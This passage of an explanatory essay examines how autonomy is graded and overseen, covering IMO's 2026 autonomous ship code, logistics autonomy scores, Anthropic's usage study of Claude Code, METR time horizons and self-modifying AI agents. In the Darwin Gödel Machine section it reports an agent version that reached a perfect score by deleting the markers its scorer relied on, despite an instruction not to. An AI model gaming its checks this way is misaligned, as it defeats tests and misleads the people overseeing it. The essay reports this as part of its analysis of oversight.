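These degrees combine where the people are with who makes the decisions. A degree 3 ship need not be autonomous at all, since somebody ashore may be steering it by hand. No degree fits well for a ship that navigates itself across the ocean while a crew looks after the engines. IMO accepted from the start that one ship might operate at several degrees during a voyage.

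The degrees were good enough for sorting treaties. A rule that requires a lookout on the bridge is a problem at degree 3, where the ship has no crew aboard, regardless of how capable its software is. When the exercise ended in 2021, IMO still envisaged a future code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy".

### The code of May 2026

IMO adopted that code in May 2026 without the four degrees. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree", but it doesn't number the degrees. IMO's current web page, *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*, doesn't list them either. Some of the trade press missed the change. For example, gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that the Code covers all four.

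The Code treats autonomy function by function and assigns no grades. For each phase of a voyage, the owner has to state which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software performs each one, who or what supervises it, and from where. For example, a person ashore might steer a ship out of port and software might steer it across open water, while people on board handle the cargo throughout. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, argues that a single label hides these arrangements, and that a port or a pilot needs to know who has authority during the approach.

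This is close to the table of tasks that the Defense Science Board wanted instead of levels. The Code's definition of a "control action" lists the same four functions as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

The Code also separates the limits of one system from the limits of the whole ship. Each system has an operating domain and should be able to detect whether it is still inside that domain. The ship has an "operational envelope". If fog blocks the cameras' view but radar still gives a good enough picture, the camera system has left its domain while the ship remains within its envelope, and the voyage can continue in what the Code calls a degraded state. If the radar also fails, the ship might leave its envelope, and it must then enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and tested in advance. Contingency plans cover more serious situations.

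A car's usual fallback is to stop, but a ship that stops its engines keeps moving for a long time and then drifts. Drifting is fine in mid-ocean but dangerous beside a reef. A ship may therefore need several independent fallback states, and people ashore or the ship's software should be able to drop the anchor in an emergency.

The Code requires every ship to have a human master, who may be ashore unless there are people on board. Only one master can be responsible at a time. The master must approve a voyage plan, and any change to it, before the navigation system can use it. This approval point corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The Code has no similar requirement for each turn to avoid a collision, where waiting for approval could cause one. The master can still override the system at any time, and the override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system.

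The UN's rules for cars, by contrast, lean toward limiting when a person can take over. Inside Global Tech gives an example of a safeguard against misuse: disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. A passenger who grabs the wheel at 130 km/h may well be more dangerous than the software, whereas a ship's master is a trained professional and usually has more time.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and IMO has invited governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives a timetable in which governments first gain experience with the voluntary version. IMO then expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.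 Some software updates already call for a new survey of the ship.

### Can a function be autonomous if someone must be ready to take over?

Shani Friedman, a specialist in the law of the sea at the University of Haifa, thinks the Code comes close to contradicting itself (*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, 2026). The advanced draft she examined defined autonomous systems as ones that work without human assistance or interaction, but it also required human oversight and control. She doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist in practice under such rules, especially because they also required a minimum number of qualified people.

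She sees a similar problem with remote operation. A ship run by a person ashore is hardly autonomous, but if systems on the ship and ashore exchange messages without any person involved, people are no longer at the centre of shipping, where IMO says it wants them.

The final text answers some of this. It defines a remote operator as a qualified person, and the required staff may work ashore, so a minimum number of people doesn't mean a minimum number on board. Its definition of "autonomous" covers only equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". Oversight is needed when those conditions no longer hold or were badly specified.

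A machine can therefore allow people to intervene without needing them to. A lift that takes people to the fourth floor without anyone's help is still automatic if it has an emergency button. The button gives a person power over the lift, but the definition covers only what the equipment can do.

But the Code calls for more than an emergency button. The people responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. To be prepared, somebody has to be awake, qualified, informed about this particular ship and free to act, which is at least as much as SAE asks of the person in a level 3 car. So I think Friedman is right that, in practice, an owner who follows the Code can't run a ship with nobody standing by, even if its software never needs help.

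The Code requires people who can always step in, which may be impossible in two situations. The first is when a remote operator is in charge of several ships, which the Code allows. If two of them need help at once, the operator can't be ready for both, and IMO lists adding a second ship as a reason to review an earlier approval. The second is a lost connection, when a crewless ship must enter a fallback state and keep itself safe because nobody can take over. This conflict is more serious than the one Friedman found in the definitions, because the Code plans for a loss of contact that makes its own requirement impossible to meet.

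There are still legal reasons to keep a person involved. Friedman points out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats pollution as something humans do, so it could be unclear whether a spill caused entirely by a ship's software counts as pollution. She suggests that keeping a role for people in the Code might help solve this, though it would somewhat limit autonomy.

The mandatory version would be clearer if it replaced "always" with specific times. For each autonomous function, an owner could state how long the ship can manage alone and how long a person ashore needs to understand the situation and take control. The present Code specifies only "ample time". In open water that may be half an hour, but in a harbour entrance it may be less than the roughly 26 seconds that Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver needed to take control when there was no emergency.

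## Measuring autonomy in systems in use

The levels for cars and ships describe what a manufacturer or owner intends a machine to do. Researchers have also tried to measure autonomy, either by scoring a system's design or by observing how long it works alone and how often people step in. According to *Defining AI Agents*, there is no standard set of such measures for AI agents. Logistics researchers have tended to build their own.

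### Scoring a factory's design

Felix Böse and Katja Windt, engineers at the University of Bremen, proposed a points system for factories and transport networks in a chapter of Hülsmann and Windt's *Understanding Autonomous Cooperation and Control in Logistics* (2007). The score measures how far machines, parts and orders make and carry out their own decisions instead of following a central plan. An assessor grades the factory or network from 0 to 3 on each of thirteen criteria. For the ability to interact, for example, a part gets 0 if it exchanges no data, 1 if others can read its data, 2 if it communicates in both directions and 3 if it coordinates its actions with others.

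Böse and Windt weighted the criteria by comparing each one with every other. In each pair, the more important criterion got 2 points, or each got 1 if they tied. The criterion of where decisions are made ranked higher in eleven of its twelve comparisons and tied in the other. It therefore got 23 of the 156 points, or about 15 per cent, while mobility got 1 point.

| Criterion | Grade 0 | Grade 3 | Weight (%) |
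|---|---|---|---|
| Where decisions are made | Whole system | Single element | 15 |
| Ability to interact | None | Coordination | 14 |
| Organisation | Hierarchy | No hierarchy | 12 |
| Number of options | None | Unlimited | 12 |
| Behaviour | Parts and whole predictable | Parts predictable, whole not | 11 |
| Goals over time | Fixed | Changing | 9 |
| Type of decision-making | Fixed | Learning | 8 |
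| Where data is processed | Centrally | Locally | 6 |
| Ability to measure | None | Itself and others | 6 |
| Ability to identify elements | None | All | 4 |
| Flexibility of resources | None | High | 2 |
| Where data is stored | Centrally | Locally | 1 |
| Mobility | None | High | 1 |

The assessor multiplies each grade by its weight and adds up the results. Böse and Windt apply this method to an imaginary factory that makes parts on either of two machines and assembles them on either of two others. One assembly machine breaks down, detects the fault from its own sensor data and reports it to the rest of the factory. In a conventional factory, a breakdown at night might go unnoticed for hours. The other assembly machine then switches its goal from keeping its stock low to staying busy, and the waiting parts arrange their own transport to it.

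This factory scores 220 out of a possible 303, or 73 per cent. Böse and Windt calculated the score with the percentages, which add up to 101 because of rounding, so the maximum is three times 101. However, they give the maximum as 468, which is three times the 156 raw points. Comparing a score with that figure makes a system look much less autonomous than it is, and would put this factory slightly below halfway.

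The catalogue also measures something narrower than its name suggests. Several criteria give higher scores for moving decisions and data away from the centre, and none records whether a person can approve or veto a decision. A warehouse that a central computer runs without human involvement would get a low score. Other criteria, such as measuring and identifying, concern capability, and "learning" concerns adaptation. Installing better sensors can therefore raise the total even if no machine has permission to do anything new.

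A higher score is not necessarily better. Böse and Windt, who worked in a publicly funded research centre for autonomous logistics, hoped that local decisions would make factories more robust. But they also expected that beyond some level of autonomy the system would become chaotic and perform worse. They wanted the score so that researchers could look for that level.

### How the weights decide the order

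Böse and Windt call their weights a first, approximate result. Different weights can change which of two systems rates as more autonomous. In an invented case with only three criteria, System A makes most of its decisions locally but is poor at interacting and measuring, while System B is good at both but makes few of its decisions locally.

| System | Local decisions | Interaction | Measuring | Score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
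|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The order reverses between the last two columns, although neither system has changed. If the second and third criteria share the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever local decisions carry more than three sevenths (about 43 per cent) of the total weight. A supplier who knows both sets of grades could choose weights that put its own product first and defend them as reasonable.

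If one system scores at least as high as another on every criterion and higher on some, weights cannot change their order. In all other cases, a buyer needs to see the separate grades. Here, the buyer would see from the grades that A leaves more decisions to its parts, which a safety officer would probably want to know whatever the total score.

Later logistics scales differ in what they grade. Schuhmacher and Hummel's *Development of a catalogue of criteria for the evaluation of the self-organization* (2020) kept the catalogue format but applied it to self-organisation in the flow of goods within a site. They also wanted the catalogue to show what a company could gain from more self-organisation. Fottner and colleagues grade each level of the work separately, which avoids the problem of weights as long as nobody averages the stages.

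Krä, Eckart and colleagues (2022), in *Levels of autonomy in production logistics*, classified individual resources rather than whole systems, to help planners choose a suitable level of autonomy for a particular factory. They found no common definition of autonomy in production logistics, although Böse and Windt had published a definition fifteen years earlier. Windt, Becker and colleagues (2010), in *A classification pattern for autonomous control methods in logistics*, studied the rules by which objects choose their routes and compared the rules' features with their performance.

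### Watching people use a coding agent

A design score can be calculated before a machine is used, but the user of an AI agent often decides how much to supervise it, and may later change that decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) therefore looked at records of use. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer.

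The study drew on two kinds of data. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it could see only single actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, so it sampled 998,481 of those actions. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records and did not read them themselves.

The study's main measure of autonomy was the length of a turn, which begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the very longest turns grew longer. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

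The figure rose smoothly rather than jumping when each new model came out. Anthropic therefore suggests that better models weren't the only cause, and that experienced users were also coming to trust the agent, giving it more ambitious work and benefiting from improvements to the product. That seems likely, although people switching to new models at different times would also smooth out any jumps.

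The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Some people may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Since new users can lower the figure, it is weak evidence of any one user's habits.

Turn length has other faults as a measure of autonomy. It makes a system appear less autonomous when a faster model finishes the same work sooner, and more autonomous when the program hangs for half an hour. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons people gave for interrupting, and found that slowness, hanging or excessive work accounted for about 17 per cent of interruptions.

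### Why approvals can fall while interruptions rise

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. Users can instead have all actions approved automatically, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 used it in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

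People who have stopped approving each step interrupt more often because interrupting is now their main way to object. Suppose Claude Code is about to delete the wrong folder. A new user who approves each command sees the request and refuses it, without needing to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned approvals off sees the deletion begin and presses stop. Both users noticed the same mistake, but only the second one adds to the interruption rate. In terms of Sheridan and Verplank's levels, the experienced user has moved from consent at level 5 towards supervision at level 6 or 7.

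Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In others, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. An interruption rate also doesn't include mistakes that nobody stopped.

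The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so any experienced user who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have been readier to trust it from the start, so part of the difference between the groups could come from who stays rather than from what people learn.

Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the other result because it compares months instead of levels of experience and counts interventions per session instead of per turn. Someone could easily cite only the statistic that supports their argument.

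Claude Code also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Only 11 per cent of stops were for approval or confirmation. A short turn can therefore mean that the user is watching closely or that the agent has reached a question it should not settle alone.

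### Agents built by other companies

The sample of single actions gives a broader but less clear view. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions, and that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 per cent of actions) than in minimal ones (87 per cent). The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because when the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

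Claude also scored the actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks on whether a computer system was healthy averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A company that monitored only highly autonomous actions would miss the handling of these chemicals. The scores are useful for comparing groups of actions but not as absolute measurements, since the researchers gave Claude no fixed criteria for each number. The researchers also could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

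Nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where a user can often run the code to see whether it works, which a lawyer can't do with a contract. Auto-approval may be sensible for programmers but careless elsewhere, so its rise is weak evidence about how much freedom an agent should have in a law firm or hospital.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, the product it studied. It warns against laws that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Such laws would also make Claude Code slower and less attractive to buy. The argument may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check it because, as the newsletter Latent Space pointed out, Anthropic has usage data that nobody else has. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures turn length and human involvement in Claude Code with separate data, which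 is also proprietary.

### Task length

The best-known figure in discussions of AI autonomy is the "time horizon", which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of five hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert five hours. The figure does not measure how long an agent can act autonomously, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states.

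To find the horizon, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful ones take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to this formula for the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the agent has a one in two chance of success. Companies usually want better odds. If b were 1, an agent with a horizon of five hours would have at least an 80 per cent chance only on tasks that take a person up to an hour and a quarter.

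The 50 per cent success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator would need to know which of these groups a job belongs to before letting the agent do it unsupervised.

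Anthropic compares METR's figure for its Claude Opus 4.5 model, nearly five hours, with the length of turns in Claude Code, where only one in a thousand then lasted more than 42 minutes. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, but concludes that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison gives that conclusion little support. The five hours are a person's working time, and METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Most turns are far shorter than that, but this may be because many users have small jobs.

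### METR's latest figures

Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was already about 12 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

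In November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a new assessment whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. This weakness matters for autonomy because an agent working alone often has to judge, without an automatic check, whether its result is good enough.

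The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

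Equal ratios on the scale don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and, in the main test set, results that a computer can check. METR times people who are new to the task, so they take longer than an employee who knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI in their own work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations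 are not METR's own measurements, so the comparison mainly challenges the use of the chart to predict what AI will do in an office.

METR is more independent than Anthropic on this subject because it doesn't sell the models, but it has its own priorities. It tends to choose evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace many office workers. The "12 hours" on the chart refers to the difficulty of a task, and a manager would be wrong to read it as the time an agent can safely be left unsupervised.

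## How a system adapts itself and where a person can authorise the change

In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. A large database could have hundreds of settings, few administrators knew how to tune them, and a change to one part could upset the rest. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Kephart and Chess proposed that such systems should manage themselves. Administrators would supply the goals, and the software would work out how to meet them by repeating four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Engineers still use this adaptation loop, now for robots as well as databases.

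### The loop in the warehouse

Kephart and Chess separated the part of a system that does the work from the part that changes it. In the warehouse vehicle, the working part is the software that steers, brakes and carries pallets. The managing part is a second program that checks how well the first performs and adjusts it. Without the second program, the vehicle could still deliver pallets, but it would always brake the same way.

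The managing part starts by monitoring. After each stop, it records the speed, the load, where braking began and how far from the obstacle the vehicle stopped. Suppose the site requires a gap of at least 1 metre, and over 400 stops the vehicle has started braking 3 metres from the obstacle and stopped about 1.5 metres from it.

It then analyses these records against its goals of keeping the required gap and otherwise losing as little time as possible. It finds half a metre to spare and works out options, such as braking at 2.8, 2.65 or 2.5 metres. In the planning step it chooses 2.5 metres and decides when to switch. Weyns, in *Software Engineering of Self-Adaptive Systems*, points out that a change must not interfere with work in progress, so the vehicle should switch while parked rather than halfway through a stop. Finally, it executes the plan by replacing the old figure and goes back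 to monitoring.

All four steps use a shared store of knowledge, which here holds the records, the goals and a model of how the vehicle brakes. If information is missing from this store, the system can make a bad change even when every step works properly. Suppose none of the 400 stops was on a wet floor, where the vehicle needs 2.5 metres to stop instead of 1.5. Under the old rule it would stop half a metre from a person, which is too close but harmless, while under the new rule it would stop only on reaching them.

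### Is it still self-adaptation if somebody approves it?

*Self-Adaptation* (Liegener, 2012), a glossary entry from a European research network on software services, gives the strictest definition, which requires the system to carry out every step, decision and action itself. A process that relies on any human intervention is "human-in-the-loop adaptation". Under this definition, if the safety officer has to click "accept" before the new distance takes effect, the vehicle isn't adapting itself, even though it gathered the records, made the diagnosis and chose the distance.

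Weyns's looser definition allows minimal human interference. It fits more real systems, but "minimal" is hard to define. For example, one click takes little effort but determines whether anything changes. The strict definition is more useful for assigning responsibility because it depends on whether a change can take effect without anyone agreeing to it.

Even the strict definition does not cover when the person agreed to the change. Suppose the safety officer decided last year that any braking distance between 2.5 and 3 metres was acceptable. The vehicle can now perform every step of a change within that range by itself, so the change counts as self-adaptation even though a person authorised it. Some regulators approve product changes in advance in this way.

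### What a person can decide at each step

| Step | What the vehicle does | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Records its stops | Which records count |
| Analyse | Concludes that it brakes too early | Whether to accept this diagnosis |
| Plan | Chooses 2.5 metres | Which option to take, if any |
| Execute | Starts using the new figure | Whether and when it may do so |
| Afterwards | Records its new stops | Whether to go back to 3 metres |

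The obvious time to ask the safety officer to accept or refuse 2.5 metres is just before the change takes effect, but by then the vehicle has already decided which data to use, what the problem is and which options to consider.

The officer can catch the missing wet-floor stops in less time by setting a condition on the data in advance. The officer could specify once that any change to the brakes must be based on at least 50 stops on a wet floor. That condition would have blocked the proposal without anyone present when the vehicle made its calculation.

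A person should also check the diagnosis, because the same records can support more than one. For example, the vehicle may be stopping early because it has mostly carried light loads this month. In that case, it needs a braking distance that depends on weight, and a shorter fixed distance would be a mistake.

Before the change takes effect, the officer can ask for a trial instead of answering yes or no. Kephart and Chess suggest running a new component alongside a trusted one that does the same job. The vehicle could keep braking at 3 metres for a month while it logs where it would have braked under the new rule and calculates the gap that would have remained.

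In the paper's main example of undoing a change, an accounting system installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find errors in the output of three of them, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. It then works out which module caused the errors and sends a report to a developer, who fixes it. Letting the system revert on its own but leaving the repair to a person seems sensible, because people have already accepted the old version. Reverting is less safe if other machines have adapted in the meantime. For example, if the vehicles behind a car have learned to follow more closely because it brakes late, its sudden return to braking at 3 metres could cause a collision.

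### From a setting to a goal

Changing 3 metres to 2.5 metres alters one number. A system might also make larger changes to itself, which can be ranked by how much an approver has to accept unseen.

| What changes | Example | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| A setting | The vehicle brakes at 2.5 metres instead of 3 | One number |
| A component | It replaces its obstacle-detection software | Everything that relies on detecting obstacles |
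| A decision rule | It brakes according to load and floor, not at a fixed distance | Every combination of load and floor |
| The learning method | It gives recent stops more weight than old ones | Every rule it may later learn |
| The goal | It puts deliveries per hour ahead of the 1-metre gap | Every later choice made for that goal |

An officer who approves one change has not approved the next one down the table, because the evidence for the first doesn't cover the second. Tests at 2.5 metres, for example, are not evidence about 2.2 metres, which a new learning method might produce next month. An officer who approves the learning method is therefore accepting figures that nobody has calculated yet.

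Kephart and Chess left people to set the goals. They expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce human error, but also to magnify the consequences of any mistake in the goals, which would be very hard to trace. They also warned that an attacker who altered a system's goals would gain far more power than one who attacked an ordinary system. If someone removes the 1-metre gap from the vehicle's goals, the loop will still work as designed, but it will produce ever shorter braking distances.

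The ranking shows how much an approval covers, but not how dangerous the change is. A delivery robot may get a new voice interface without affecting how it drives, whereas one wrong number in its brake settings could kill someone. In *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Diemert and Weber (2022) therefore classify changes by their effect on safety and on the safety case. Their example is a water heater that becomes dangerous if its water stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds.

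In the simplest version, a separate safety device cuts off the water and the power in time, whatever the heater does. The heater may then adapt freely as long as it can't affect that device. In another version, the heater chooses among ten settings, and engineers have shown before installation that all ten are safe wherever the heater is allowed to operate.

The same ten settings need more care if some are safe only in certain conditions. Setting 9 heats the water intensely and suits fast-flowing water below 2 °C. The heater may switch to it only after measuring the incoming water for a long time, and the argument for its safety no longer holds if the water warms up. A heater that redesigns its own neural network is the hardest to approve, because nobody can test every possible network in advance. This heater has to test each candidate network in simulation. After the change, it monitors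 how long the water stays within 5 per cent of the limit and resets itself if the total time gets too high.

The vehicle's new braking distance resembles setting 9. The safety officer could approve 2.5 metres for dry floors only and require the vehicle to return to 3 metres when it detects water. That would save time on most days without relying on records that don't exist.

### AI models that change themselves

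An AI agent can adapt by changing its memory, its instructions, the program code around its model, or the model's trained weights. A person can read a line of memory or an instruction and delete it. Code takes more skill to review, but a programmer can compare the old and new versions line by line. Weights are numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can see from the numbers alone what a model has just learned, so an approver has to rely on tests.

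The part of a system that changes does not determine how much of the system's behaviour the change affects. If an agent adds the note "users dislike being asked for confirmation" to its memory, this one line may affect hundreds of its later decisions.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code while its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays frozen. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers used tests instead.

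In each round, the system picked an earlier version of the agent, favouring versions that scored well and had few descendants. That version read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of itself. The system tested the copy on programming tasks and kept it if it ran and could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent's changes to itself included adding finer editing tools and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best.

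The changes also seem to have made the agent better at changing itself. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon levelled off.

No person approved the individual changes. The researchers chose the tests and the selection procedure, which the agent could not edit, and confined it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits. Two of the best version's ancestors scored lower than the versions immediately before them, so a supervisor who accepted only improvements would have rejected them. It therefore makes more sense for a person to approve such a system before it moves from the sandbox to real use than between experiments.

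A person approving a change needs to see more than its score, because the highest-scoring version may not be the best one. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used tools. One version got a perfect score after only two changes, but it had removed the markers that the scoring program relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Another version scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing the false reports.

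*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method for having a language model change its own weights. The model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications. It then trains on this list and answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. If the answers improve, further training teaches the model to write more lists like that one, so SEAL also changes how the model teaches itself.

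After training on a single passage and its own lists, a fairly small model answered 47.0 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passage alone. Using lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave a slightly lower score of 46.3 per cent. In a second experiment, an even smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to the right answer 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent before it had learned how to choose. That test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

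As the model learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. Someone could approve every update because each improved the answers about its own passage, and still end up with a model that had lost much of what it had learned. An approver needs to test the combined effect of all the updates as well as the effect of the latest one.

People also supplied the questions used to test whether an update had worked. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write these questions itself. This would let SEAL learn from texts that come without questions, but it would also remove people's main control over what the model learns.

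### The successors of 2026

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a progression from the Gödel machine, which needed proof before changing itself, through the Darwin Gödel Machine, which needed only test results, to systems that can also edit their own procedure for making changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built one of these systems in *Hyperagents* (2026). In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed program written by people generated the agent's instructions on what to improve. A hyperagent can rewrite that program too, which puts it near the learning method in the ranking above.

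One of its tasks was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Its score rose from zero to 71 per cent in 100 rounds, though it started at zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A second test separated skill at a task from skill at making changes. The researchers took hyperagents that had practised on research papers and robots, and had them build a program for grading mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds the program scored 63 per cent, while the original hyperagent's typical result was still zero. Transferring only the procedure for making changes gave 62 per cent, so the improvement lay mostly in that procedure. This head start gave no clear long-term advantage. With 200 rounds and freedom to keep rewriting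 the procedure, an experienced hyperagent reached 64 per cent and one that started from scratch reached 61, which is not a significant difference.

In the main experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not let the hyperagents change the tests or the selection procedure, partly for safety. They have since tried letting the system improve the selection procedure as well. They warn that such systems could change much faster than people can check them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that as self-modification becomes more open-ended, it gets harder to ensure that a system keeps improving and doesn't degenerate.

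The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools while working on a task. There is no natural pause between making a change and using it, so a person can only authorise, before the task begins, the kinds of change the agent may make.

### When people can no longer step in

If self-adapting systems become reliable enough, they may reach what De Lemos (2020), in *Human in the Loop*, calls the "point of no return", the stage at which any human involvement in running a system seems to do more harm than good. The term comes from aviation, where it means the point in a flight beyond which an aircraft can't get back to where it took off. For example, a driver who brakes during a critical manoeuvre by an autonomous car may cause the accident they feared, because pressing the brake can have different effects depending on how the car's software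 is configured at that moment, which the driver can't see.

De Lemos compares this with two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max. A flight control component repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not understand why because nobody had told them it existed. The crashes show that trained people can fare badly with a machine whose configuration they don't know, and a machine that reconfigures itself can put them in that position again after every change. The crashes are not evidence that self-adaptation is dangerous, because the component was not self-adaptive.

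How much harm people do when they step in depends partly on how well someone has explained the system's changes to them. If a company never explains its vehicles' changes, its staff will make mistakes when they intervene, and the company may treat those mistakes as a reason to remove the staff.

A company that removes the people running a system can hire them back, but the change becomes hard to reverse once nobody understands the system well enough to run it. De Lemos describes software that adapts several times, meets a problem it can't solve and calls for an administrator, who can't work out how it reached its present state. Keeping an older version that people still know how to operate would help, provided they practise with it. Taking out a car's steering wheel and pedals, which de Lemos also considers, would be much harder to undo.

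### Keeping people involved "just enough"

In *If a System is Learning to Self-adapt, Who's Teaching?*, Elkhatib and Elhabbash (2021) accept that automation is pushing people out of the loop, but want to keep them in it "just enough" to steer how the system develops. They argue that the more a system does alone, the more critical the remaining human interventions become.

They see five jobs for people in different parts of the loop. In monitoring, people can judge the quality of the data, for example when road markings are too patchy for a self-driving car. In analysis, they can notice early that a learned rule fits past data too closely. In planning, they can consider things that software doesn't measure, such as fairness. People should also make some decisions themselves, such as pronouncing a patient dead, and regularly check whether the system's goals are still the right ones.

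This is a two-page position paper without an experiment. Machines have already taken over part of the job of noticing when learning goes wrong, which Elkhatib and Elhabbash thought people did more quickly. One of the hyperagents recorded in its notes that a recent change had made it accept 94 per cent of research papers, diagnosed an overcorrection and wrote stricter criteria. Checking the goals is harder to hand over to a machine, because a system that judges its own goals needs a further goal to judge them by, and somebody has to choose that one.

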